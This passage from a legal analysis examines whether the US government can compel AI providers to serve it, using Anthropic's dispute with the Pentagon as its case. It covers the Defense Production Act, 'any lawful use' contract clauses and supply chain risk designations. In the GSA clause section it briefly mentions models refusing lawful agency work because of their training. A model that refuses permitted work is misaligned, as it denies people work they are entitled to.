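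Without such rules, a provider would escape the presumption but would still have to justify the cost of each precaution. Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons would be easier to defend than its restriction on mass surveillance. Its doubts about Claude's reliability in autonomous weapons are a claim about danger, which a developer can support by testing how often its model makes mistakes. On mass surveillance, Anthropic argued that the law has not caught up with the technology. A carrier is in a much weaker position to make that argument, because it amounts to refusing a lawful purpose that the carrier thinks should be unlawful.

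The Pentagon could answer that it tests every model before using it in operations and therefore already does the regulator's job. Its testing is relevant evidence, particularly since it knows far more than Anthropic does about how weapons behave in combat. But the Pentagon would be judging the safety of its own purchase, while the agencies the railroads had to defer to were not the ones asking them to carry the fuel.

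Telephone companies have clearer guidance than AI providers do when the police ask for their help. Lawrence describes several statutes in which Congress set out what information the authorities may request, what procedure they must follow and when a judge must review the request. A telephone company can follow those rules without forming its own view of the investigation. An AI provider could do the same if Congress wrote equivalent rules for AI surveillance or gave the job to a new agency. But a provider under a duty to serve would then find it much harder to defend any limit stricter than the official rules.

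## When can a government compel a company to serve it?

A US company can ordinarily refuse to sell to the government, just as it can refuse any other customer. If an agency and a supplier can't agree on terms, the agency has to buy elsewhere. Congress has made exceptions, mostly for war and national defence, and several apply only to carriers. The broadest one that applies to companies in general is the Defense Production Act. It would probably let the Pentagon get Claude ahead of other customers, but it is much less certain that it would let the Pentagon buy Claude without Anthropic's usage limits.

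### Carriers in wartime

As a shipper in the nuclear fuel cases, the government had no better claim to service than a utility. Congress has given it a stronger claim in other laws. The Pacific Railroad Act of 1862 granted land and loans to the companies building the first transcontinental line. In return, they had to carry troops, mail and munitions whenever a federal department asked, and give the government preference over other customers. The government had to pay fair rates, but no more than private customers paid. In 1906 Congress let the president require all interstate railroads to put military traffic first during war or when war was threatened.

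When the United States entered the First World War, officials put priority tags on so much freight that the tags no longer showed which shipments were urgent, and loaded cars piled up near the eastern ports. President Wilson took control of the railroads on 28 December 1917 under a 1916 statute. Congress guaranteed the owners their average operating income from the three years to June 1917, and the government returned the lines on 1 March 1920. The government also ran the telephone and telegraph companies for a year from August 1918.

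Wilson took over the railroads because they couldn't coordinate their traffic, not because they had refused to carry soldiers, so the episode is weak evidence of how Congress would treat a carrier that objected to what the army was doing.

Section 606 of the Communications Act gives the president similar powers today. During a war, the president can order carriers to put essential defence messages first. After proclaiming a state or threat of war, the president can also close facilities for wire communication or put a federal department in charge of them, with just compensation for the owners. The priority power covers only carriers under the Act, so it probably does not cover internet access, which the Sixth Circuit has ruled is an information service. The takeover power is not limited to carriers and might extend to the networks that connect data centres, but control of a network would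 not give the government a right to the models running on it.

### The telephone company and the iPhone

In 1976 the FBI was investigating an illegal gambling business in New York and wanted to record the numbers dialled from two telephones. A federal judge authorised the recording and ordered the New York Telephone Company to help. The company told the FBI where to find the suspects' lines but refused to lease the spare lines that agents needed to install the equipment unnoticed. The agents searched the neighbourhood for four days and found no other inconspicuous way to install it.

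The Supreme Court upheld the order in *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977) under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders they need to make their other decisions effective. Justice White reasoned that the suspects were using the company's own equipment, that helping required little effort and the FBI would pay for it, and that the FBI could not do the job alone. He also thought the company had no substantial interest in refusing, because it was "a highly regulated public utility with a duty to serve the public". The company already used similar devices to check bills and detect fraud.

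Four justices dissented on this point. Justice Stevens objected that Congress had never given courts a general power to make private parties assist the police.

Federal investigators relied on the same law when they wanted Apple's help to get into locked iPhones. In a Brooklyn drug case, Apple could extract the data without writing new software and had helped with dozens of similar phones before, but Magistrate Judge James Orenstein refused to order it to help in February 2016. He reasoned in part that Apple, unlike the telephone company, was not a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public, so it was free to put its customers' privacy ahead of the investigators' wishes. He also found that Congress had considered this kind of duty but had not imposed it.

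In California, another magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable security features on a phone used by one of the attackers in the 2015 San Bernardino shooting. Apple objected, and the government withdrew its request after someone else unlocked the phone. It also dropped its appeal in the Brooklyn case after obtaining the passcode, so no higher court decided how far the telephone ruling extends.

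The cases differ in the burden on the companies as well as their legal status, since leasing a spare line is far less trouble than writing software to defeat a phone's security. But in the Brooklyn case, Apple already knew how to give the help requested, and its legal status still mattered to the judge. A company with a duty to serve the public has a harder time arguing that it has a legitimate interest in refusing.

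Congress has also given telecommunications carriers duties that most technology companies do not have. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires carriers to design their networks so that police can carry out authorised wiretaps. The Act exempts information services, but the FCC later applied the duty to broadband access.

Common carrier status can therefore increase a government's power over a provider. A startup such as Windsurf might welcome a law that made Anthropic a carrier, since it could then insist on access to Claude. But Anthropic would also lose some of its grounds for resisting the FBI. A neutrality rule could avoid much of this by stating that it creates no duty to assist the government. The telephone case involved a court order, evidence of a crime and minor technical help, so it does not support the idea that a utility must supply the military with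 whatever it wants.

### How a priority order works

The Defense Production Act applies whether or not a company is a carrier. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, to direct steel and other industrial goods to the military. Its main power, set out in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, lets the president require companies to perform defence contracts before any others. To ensure that priority, the president can also make any company capable of doing the work accept such a contract. A separate power lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities.

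The president has delegated most of this work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Commerce Department handles industrial resources, while other departments handle energy, food, health and transport. Commerce authorises other agencies, including the Pentagon, to put a priority rating of DX or DO on orders for approved programmes. DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of unrated orders.

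If the Pentagon placed a DO order for the next version of Claude Gov, the order would need a rating, a signature, a statement that it was for national defence, and a delivery date, which could not be "immediately" or "as soon as possible". Anthropic would have 15 working days to accept or reject it in writing, or 10 for a DX order. An emergency order can require an answer within hours, but only in response to an actual or imminent hazard. If Anthropic accepted, it would have to delay other work where necessary and pass the rating on to its suppliers, so a cloud company might have to put Anthropic's request for computing power ahead of other customers' requests.

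Anthropic could not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, or impose different terms. If it couldn't meet the delivery date, it would have to reject the order and offer the earliest date it could meet. Otherwise it would have to accept the order, unless one of five grounds for rejection applied.

| Permitted ground for rejecting a rated order | Likely use to a model provider |
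|---|---|
| The buyer will not meet the seller's "regularly established terms of sale or payment" | Strong if a usage policy counts as a term of sale |
| The seller does not supply the item or perform the service | Strongest against an order for a retrained model |
| The seller makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years | Could protect a model that the developer uses only internally |
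| The buyer makes the item or performs the service itself | None against the Pentagon, because the rule excludes the US government |
| Accepting would violate another rule or order under the same powers | Little, unless two orders conflict |

A company that rejects an order on any of these grounds must not discriminate among its customers, and the Commerce Department can override all five. The Pentagon can put a rating on an order, but it would need Commerce's help to override a ground for rejection.

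Transport companies have less room to refuse than other companies. The Code of Federal Regulations lets a supplier of civil transportation reject an order for a service it is "not capable" of providing, whereas other companies can reject an order for a service they do not perform. A carrier may therefore have to provide a service it does not already perform if it is capable of doing so.

The criminal penalties are small for a large company. *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), a guide by the chip manufacturer SkyWater Technology for its suppliers, lists them as a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both for a wilful violation. Prison is a more serious threat to an executive than the fine is to the company. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, which could stop a supplier's other work until it has filled the rated orders.

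The Defense Production Act protects a company from damages if obeying an order makes it break a contract with someone else. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, but the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists the section containing this protection among the exceptions.

### Is a usage policy a term of sale?

Two days before Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth threatened to use the Act to obtain Claude without restrictions. The next day, Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the legal answer depended on whether the government was demanding the existing model without Anthropic's contractual limits or a retrained model. The Pentagon probably wanted the existing model, since it was trying to replace two contract terms.

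The government could argue that Claude without those terms is the same product, because the model's parameters and abilities would not change. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of what it sells, and that it offers nobody a version without them. Rozenshtein considers the question open and quotes another legal analyst, Charlie Bullock, who thought neither side had "a slam dunk".

Under the ordinary rules for rated orders, though, Anthropic might have a ground for rejection whether its limits are part of the product or terms of sale. If they are part of the product, the Pentagon is ordering an item that Anthropic does not supply. If they are terms of sale, the Pentagon is unwilling to meet them. The government's argument that the product is the same without the limits defeats the first objection but strengthens the second, because it implies that the limits are terms of sale.

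The government would have to argue that the regulation does not protect usage policies. It could say that "terms of sale or payment" means commercial matters such as price, credit and delivery, and that a supplier should not be able to defeat a defence order by banning defence uses in its standard contract. This is a serious argument, because the Act would be of little use if any company could escape it so easily. But sellers of software and other technology routinely restrict how customers may use their products, and nothing in the regulation's wording excludes such restrictions.

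The government could also argue that Anthropic's terms were not "regularly established". Anthropic had written a special policy for the Pentagon, offered during the talks to drop most of the remaining restrictions, and apparently discussed exceptions to the last two. But those two limits had been in its Pentagon policy from the start. Under this rule, a limit is easier to defend if the provider keeps it in every contract instead of waiving it for favoured customers.

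Anthropic's usage policy also could not impose a restriction on rated orders that it did not apply to comparable customers. Unequal treatment would have been a weak objection to Anthropic's actual terms, which placed fewer restrictions on the Pentagon than on commercial customers.

If Commerce overrode the grounds for rejection, the dispute would move to the statute itself, which lets the president require acceptance "for the purpose of assuring such priority". That wording fits a factory too busy with civilian orders to make tanks better than it fits the Pentagon's complaint. The Pentagon already had Claude and wanted different terms, which priority over other customers would not have given it.

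Rozenshtein thinks the allocation power gives the government a better argument, because it lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* requires companies to accept and comply with every allocation order, with some exceptions. But the government has barely used this power since the Korean War, when it rationed metals such as copper and aluminium between military and civilian factories. Commerce's policy also reserves allocation for shortages that priority orders can't solve. A court might accept that the broad wording covers a dispute over contract terms, but it would have little precedent to rely on.

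### Could an order require a different model?

An order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend, because the result would look much more like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest court, has examined whether the Act can force a company to supply something it does not normally make. Rozenshtein reports that Baker found the Department of Homeland Security and its emergency management agency believe it can. Baker thought Congress should have stated such a power clearly if it meant to grant one. The Supreme Court has become more sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers from ambiguous statutes, which would also help Anthropic.

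The government could reply that the Act's definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item, and that retraining a model could qualify. It could also point out that Anthropic had already trained Claude Gov to handle classified material, so adapting models for national security customers is a service the company performs. That history makes it harder for Anthropic to reject every order for a modified model, just as years of private contracts made it harder for the railroads to refuse nuclear fuel. Still, Anthropic could fairly distinguish training a model to handle classified material from training one to do work the company believes it cannot do safely.

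The Apple cases are an imperfect guide. Rozenshtein points out that the All Writs Act only fills gaps in other laws, while the Defense Production Act expressly allows compulsion. The government would therefore start from a stronger position than the FBI did against Apple. A court might still hesitate to make a company build something at odds with its product.

The government would also face a practical problem, because the Act's priority power does not cover employment contracts. An order could bind Anthropic but could not make its researchers stay. In 2016 some Apple engineers told the *New York Times* that they might resign rather than write the software the FBI wanted. A steel mill can replace its workers more easily than an AI company can replace the people who know how to train its models. The Pentagon would also have to rely on reluctant staff for a system whose flaws it could find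 only by testing.

### Taking property

The government has a separate power to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. The president generally needs a statute to use it. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court rejected the seizure in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v Sawyer* because no statute authorised it.

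The original Defense Production Act allowed the government to requisition property. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, so the government can no longer use the Act to seize a model directly.

Two other laws do allow seizures. The U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*, part of the old military draft law, lets the government take possession when a company refuses to prioritize a qualifying order or fails to fill it on time. Another section of the U.S. Code lets the president seize a plant that makes arms or "necessary supplies for the armed forces" if its owner refuses such an order, but only during war or when war is imminent. Congress wrote both laws with factories in mind, so a court would have to decide whether a data centre is a plant and whether a model is an article or a supply.

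The Pentagon may not have needed to seize anything, because it already held working copies of Claude Gov. If it used one for a forbidden purpose, Anthropic could claim breach of contract, or copyright infringement if copyright protects a model's parameters, which courts have not settled. Under federal law, a company with either claim can generally recover only money from the government. Anthropic might therefore have won damages for unauthorised surveillance but been unable to stop it. An order under the Defense Production Act would have mattered more for future models, which only Anthropic could supply.

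### Compelled speech

Anthropic could also argue that an order violated the First Amendment. As with a statute, it would have a better case against an order to retrain Claude than against one that only removed contract terms. Rozenshtein considers the free speech question about retraining unsettled. Apple made a related argument in the San Bernardino case, that computer code is speech, but the government withdrew before a court could rule.

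The argument is weaker than it would be for a public chatbot. When the Supreme Court made law schools admit military recruiters, it reasoned in part that nobody would mistake the recruiters' views for the schools' own. A military analyst using a model that the Pentagon had forced Anthropic to modify would be even less likely to take its answers for Anthropic's opinions. The government could also claim a compelling need for the model. That claim would be stronger if Anthropic were the only possible supplier, but xAI had already agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for all lawful purposes.

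Anthropic's best defence against an order that only removed contract terms is in the statute and the regulations, not the First Amendment.

### The threat and what followed

The AP reported that some experts considered Hegseth's threatened use of the Act unprecedented. The Biden administration had applied the Act to AI, but only to make developers report on their training and safety tests, under its information-gathering provisions. Republicans had called that reporting requirement overreach.

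Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected the next day. Warren said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) that Congress's purpose in passing the Act was not to give the administration "tools to extort American companies". The senators warned that the threat would destroy support for the Act in both parties.

A threat can work even if a court would reject the order behind it. A company that refuses a formal order risks criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to obey under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order. Some companies would give in before that point. Anthropic did not, and on 27 February the administration designated it a supply chain risk instead, having apparently dropped the idea of compelling it, as Lawfare reported. The two measures are hard to reconcile, since compelling a company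 to supply a product implies that the government needs it, while the designation excludes the product as too dangerous to use.

No order to an AI company under the Act has become public since then. The administration has used the law mainly to subsidise energy and mining. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $1 billion fund whose payments include $42 million in October for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

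Congress has extended the Act but has not yet rewritten it. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025, was revived, and was then due to expire on 30 September 2026. A stopgap funding bill moved that date to 11 December (the draft text is in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the bill became law in early September.

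In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a longer renewal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would extend the Defense Production Act until 2031, raise the maximum fine for disobeying an order from $10,000 to $100,000, and limit certain presidential powers to a declared emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) suggests that this limit could narrow the priority power, and notes that the Senate had no matching bill by August.

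The condition might not have protected Anthropic. The bill would add it to a subsection about controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, which an order for one company's model would not do. Presidents can also easily declare national emergencies. Another clause would let agencies waive or revise their regulations to buy "critical technologies" faster. If that term covers frontier models, an agency could set aside the rule that lets a seller insist on its regular terms. That rule is probably a provider's best defence against an order to drop its usage policy.

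## Can a government insist on "any lawful use" as a condition of purchase?

A US agency that wants a model without usage limits can make an any-lawful-use term a condition of its contracts, which is simpler than using the Defense Production Act. The Supreme Court gave the government wide freedom to set such conditions in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), after steel companies objected to a rule that federal suppliers pay minimum wages. The Court reasoned that the government, like a private buyer, may choose whom it deals with and set the terms of its purchases.

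The government's freedom to set purchase conditions has limits. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because it controlled their speech outside the funded programme. An any-lawful-use term is easier to defend because it covers only what the government does with the product it buys. A demand that Anthropic drop its usage limits for every customer would be much harder to justify.

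An agency can use a contract to seek much of what a duty to serve would impose by law. The Pentagon and the main civilian purchasing agency tried this in early 2026, though the civilian agency retreated within four months.

### The Pentagon's order

In its AI strategy memorandum of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Secretary Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

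The memorandum bound Pentagon officials, not companies. It would affect a provider only when the provider negotiated or renewed a contract. Hegseth also supplied only the phrase and left the drafting to others, so companies that accepted the principle could still negotiate the surrounding wording.

### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that federal agencies can order from. On 6 March, a week after the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic, it released a draft clause for AI purchases. The law firm Burr & Forman linked the release to public attention to the Anthropic dispute in its alert *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

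GSA's draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), went further than the Pentagon's memorandum. It would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the discretionary policies of the contractor or the model's developer. The clause would have overridden any conflicting terms set by the company.

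These rules would have affected each layer of restriction differently. A usage policy would have had no effect where it prohibited a lawful use. A provider would also have had to switch off any safeguard around the model that blocked requests for policy reasons. But the draft stated that the ban on refusals did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights, the learned parameters that determine its answers. Refusals that came from training could therefore have remained, and an agency could have had the same problem the CDC had with Claude.

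The draft let the two sides agree to revise the licence for a particular order, so its terms were less absolute than they looked. A provider whose model an agency badly wanted might have restored some of its limits on use this way, though a small company would have had less chance of doing so.

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. It asked for more comments because of "the complexity of the issue" in its Federal Register notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The licence was still irrevocable, but *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), by the law firm Venable, quotes new wording that made it "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order. The government would get the commercially available features it needed for that work. Venable's list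 of rights under the revised licence does not include a ban on refusals.

The other main changes also favoured sellers. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares the two drafts.

| Subject | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes and scope of work in the contract or order |
| Contracts covered | All contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts where a language model processes government data, with exceptions |
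| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors must use US-controlled models as much as possible |
| Seller's liability for the cost of removing a politically biased system | No cap, and no chance to fix the problem first | A cap, written notice and a chance to fix the problem |
| Trade secrets | No express protection | No duty to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets |

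Under the June wording, an agency could still ask for unrestricted use. The licence followed the scope of each order, so the agency could try to define that scope as every lawful purpose. But it would have to ask openly, and the seller could see what it was agreeing to. Venable therefore advised AI companies worried about how customers might use their systems to check the breadth of each order.

GSA issued the final clause in late September as a class deviation, which lets an agency change its purchasing rules before it completes formal rulemaking. Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that the clause took effect on 19 October and still overrides conflicting terms of service. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) adds that contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts, and that it remains in force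 until GSA withdraws it or finishes the formal rule. Its account of the changes after June does not mention a return to the March licence.

The final clause lets the government suspend its use of a model at any time. Contractors must also report within seven days any change that significantly weakens a model's safety guardrails. GSA had objected in March to safeguards that blocked lawful work, but it evidently still wanted to know when safeguards were weakened.

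### What xAI, OpenAI and Google accepted

xAI had accepted the Pentagon's all-lawful-use standard before Anthropic's deadline. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes plans, which Hegseth announced at SpaceX, to put xAI's Grok models on both classified and unclassified networks.

OpenAI announced its agreement on the night of 27 February and soon published extracts. The published terms let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. They barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. On surveillance, the original wording mainly required the Pentagon to follow existing law. After public criticism, the two sides added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including surveillance that relied on personal data bought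 from companies.

The weapons limit in OpenAI's contract adds very little to existing law. If the Pentagon's policy did not require human control in some situation, the contract would not require it either. The Pentagon writes that policy, and in June the president ordered Hegseth to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and review it every year. OpenAI argued that its contract fixed the relevant laws and policies as they stood when it signed. If a court agreed, the Pentagon would have to follow the older rules when using OpenAI's models, even if it relaxed them for everyone else. However, the contract's sentence on weapons refers to policy in general and does not clearly tie it to a date.

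OpenAI has a better argument about surveillance, because a ban on tracking Americans through purchased data could forbid things that current law allows. But the ban applies only to intentional surveillance, and its opening words tie it to "applicable laws". A government lawyer could argue that it therefore forbids only what those laws already forbid. A court would have good reason to reject that reading, because it would make the added sentence almost pointless.

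OpenAI relied on technical control as well as contract terms. It said it would run the models in the cloud with safeguards it chose, and involve staff with security clearances. Anthropic had no such control over the Claude Gov models at the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted the contract term that Anthropic had refused, but kept more practical ability to block a request.

Google followed in April with an agreement for classified work. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the agreement allowed any lawful government purpose. Google and the Pentagon reportedly agreed that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the agreement gave Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and it required Google to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. If the report is right, the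 language on surveillance and weapons states a shared intention, and Google could do little if the Pentagon lawfully used the models in those ways.

### The buyer's case

The strongest practical reason for the term is to ensure that a model keeps working during an operation. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) turned this concern into general policy in June. It directed national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system their staff depend on. A company also may not materially change the system without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

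But continuity and unrestricted use are different demands. A contract could bar the seller from cutting off a model during an operation and still exclude a fixed list of uses. GSA's June draft came close to this, with a licence the seller could not revoke but which covered only the agreed work. Claude Gov already addressed much of the concern about continuity, since Anthropic could not disable or alter a deployed model. OpenAI's arrangement arguably fits the president's memorandum less well, because safeguards that a company runs in its own cloud may be able to block use.

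The Pentagon also had an administrative reason to want one rule for all its suppliers. Hegseth's memorandum required systems that let staff replace components quickly, and he wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. If each model came with its own list of forbidden uses, an analyst who switched models might have to learn a new list every few months. A planning tool that combined several models would have to follow all their lists.

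This is a good argument for uniform terms, but uniform terms can still exclude some uses. The Pentagon could write its own list of excluded uses and put it in every contract. Beyond continuity and uniformity, it wanted suppliers to have no say over lawful uses. Michael's complaint about calling Anthropic for exceptions was partly about delay. A fixed list without exceptions would have removed the delay, but the Pentagon would still have objected to it.

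### The sellers' objections

Sellers object first that they cannot test a model for every lawful purpose. A developer may know that its model summarises reports well but have little evidence about how it chooses targets. An any-lawful-use term lets the customer switch from one task to the other without asking. The Pentagon can reply that it tests models itself, and the president's memorandum calls for rigorous testing. But Hegseth wrote that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In his memorandum, he listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and set up a board that could waive requirements not set by statute. A developer has some reason to doubt that the Pentagon, under those instructions, will always test as carefully as the developer would.

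The GSA drafts raised concerns about liability, but over political bias rather than dangerous uses. Under the March draft, a contractor might have had to pay the reasonable cost of removing a system if an agency ended the contract because the model was not politically neutral enough. The final clause caps that payment at 25% of the affected order and replaces most of the neutrality language with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. These changes reduce the financial risk, but they do not settle who should pay if an agency uses a model for something its developer advised against.

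The March draft would have been especially awkward for resellers. A contractor that sold another company's model to the government would have been responsible for that company's compliance, even though the company had signed nothing with GSA. A reseller of Claude would have had to promise unrestricted use, which only Anthropic could authorise. The term would therefore have put pressure on developers that never dealt with the government directly, since resellers would have had to stop offering their models if they didn't agree to it.

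The last objection is that strict terms leave an agency with fewer bidders. In August, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported objections from Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence but thought some duties on developers of open-weight models were unworkable. In October, *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir had wanted GSA to withdraw the rule entirely, and that the Alliance for Digital Innovation thought even the final version could make it harder for companies to take part.

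By then, though, companies were mostly objecting to other parts of the clause, such as its treatment of open-source AI and its rules on bias. The Pentagon's experience is better evidence about the any-lawful-use term itself. Three of the four frontier providers with Pentagon development awards accepted some version of it. The Pentagon still had suppliers after losing the fourth provider, although that provider's model, Claude, was hard to replace for top secret work.

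GSA, which had softened its terms, kept Anthropic as a supplier. On 27 October it announced an expanded agreement that gives agencies a 40% discount on Claude with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court at the time.

### A carrier's duty by contract

An any-lawful-use term and common carriage both generally bar a supplier from refusing a lawful request because it disapproves of the purpose. This is the similarity that matters most to the Pentagon, though the two arrangements differ in almost every other way.

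| Question | Common carrier's duty | Any-lawful-use term |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes it? | Every business with carrier status | Companies that choose to sign |
| Who benefits? | Any member of the public | One government customer |
| What about price? | It must be reasonable | The parties negotiate it |
| Can the supplier defend a limit as reasonable? | Yes, before a court or regulator | Usually no, unless the contract preserves the limit |
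| When does it end? | When the business gives up the service or the law changes | When the contract ends |

A provider that dislikes the "any lawful use" term can, at least in principle, stay out of the government market. That option is more realistic for a company with millions of private customers than for a defence contractor that sells almost only to the government. A provider is also not really free to refuse if the government punishes it for doing so.

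An "any lawful use" term in a government contract does not protect other customers. Windsurf could not have used it to keep its access to Claude, and a provider could accept the term for the Pentagon while refusing a hospital or a police force. Common carrier law protected people with little bargaining power, whereas the Pentagon can protect itself by refusing to buy.

An "any lawful use" term can give a government customer more power than a carrier's duty to serve would. Railroads could argue before the Interstate Commerce Commission that an extra precaution for nuclear fuel was worth its cost, though they usually lost. A provider that has accepted any lawful use without exceptions has given up that argument in advance. It also has no equivalent of the Commission to hear its case, because the agency that wants to use the model normally decides first whether the use is lawful.

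## Can a government penalise a supplier that says no?

The US government may stop buying from a supplier that refuses its terms. Anthropic never disputed this, and it had offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider. Its two lawsuits were about how much further the government could go. One court struck down most of the measures against the company. The other upheld an order that keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon.

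### The orders of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m., about an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, adding "We don't need it, we don't want it". But the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on Claude had six months to phase it out. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the phase-out.

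Hegseth posted on X a little over an hour later. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and told the Pentagon to designate it a supply chain risk. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer with one Pentagon contract from using Claude in its civilian sales office.

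Agencies obeyed within days, and some within hours. The GSA suspended Anthropic's models on the government's shared AI platform, the Department of Homeland Security blocked them with firewalls, and the agency that looks after the nuclear stockpile issued stop-work orders. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the measures together would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

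Afterwards, on 3 March, Hegseth signed two formal determinations that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, one under Section 3252 and one under Section 4713. The company received notice the next day.

### The Pentagon's reasons

The government's case rested on a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, wrote on 2 March. In the technical part, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the Pentagon would depend on "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

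The rest described how, in Michael's view, a business disagreement had become a security threat. By his account, Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, then asked for a role in approving operations, and had used the talks for publicity while becoming "increasingly hostile" in the press. Finally, he said, its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations.

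This last complaint concerned the Anthropic executive who had reportedly asked Palantir about Claude's role in the Maduro raid of 3 January. Michael wrote that the inquiry raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software.

The evidence for that fear is thin. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or the morality of the raid. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and he described it as "clearly permitted" under the existing contract. Before the penalties, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. A supplier with limits in its contract will sometimes need to ask how a customer is using the product. Questions about a secret raid might still make a commander uneasy, but asking them is very different from sabotage.

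### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

Congress passed the law that became Section 3252 to protect military computer systems from tampering. It added Section 4713 later, in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment describes Section 4713 as rarely used. The two sections define "supply chain risk" in mostly the same words, but the differences decided the litigation.

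| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| To what | National security systems | Covered information technology products |
| With what effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's operation | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's operation, or the information on it |
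| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Main check beforehand | Notice to congressional committees, with reasons | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, unless the matter is urgent |
| Where a supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Because of the last row, Anthropic had to bring two cases, and it filed both on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's order and the Section 3252 designation. On 8 April, however, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation (The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order). According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply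 chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference in military purchasing during a war.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave her final ruling on 27 August. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its AI supplier, and her decision left it free to lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. She ruled on everything the government had done beyond that.

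Lin's first ground was retaliation for speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government argued that a contract negotiation involves no protected speech. Lin disagreed because Amodei had been arguing in public about how far the government should use AI in weapons and surveillance, which was a matter of public concern whether or not he was also negotiating a contract.

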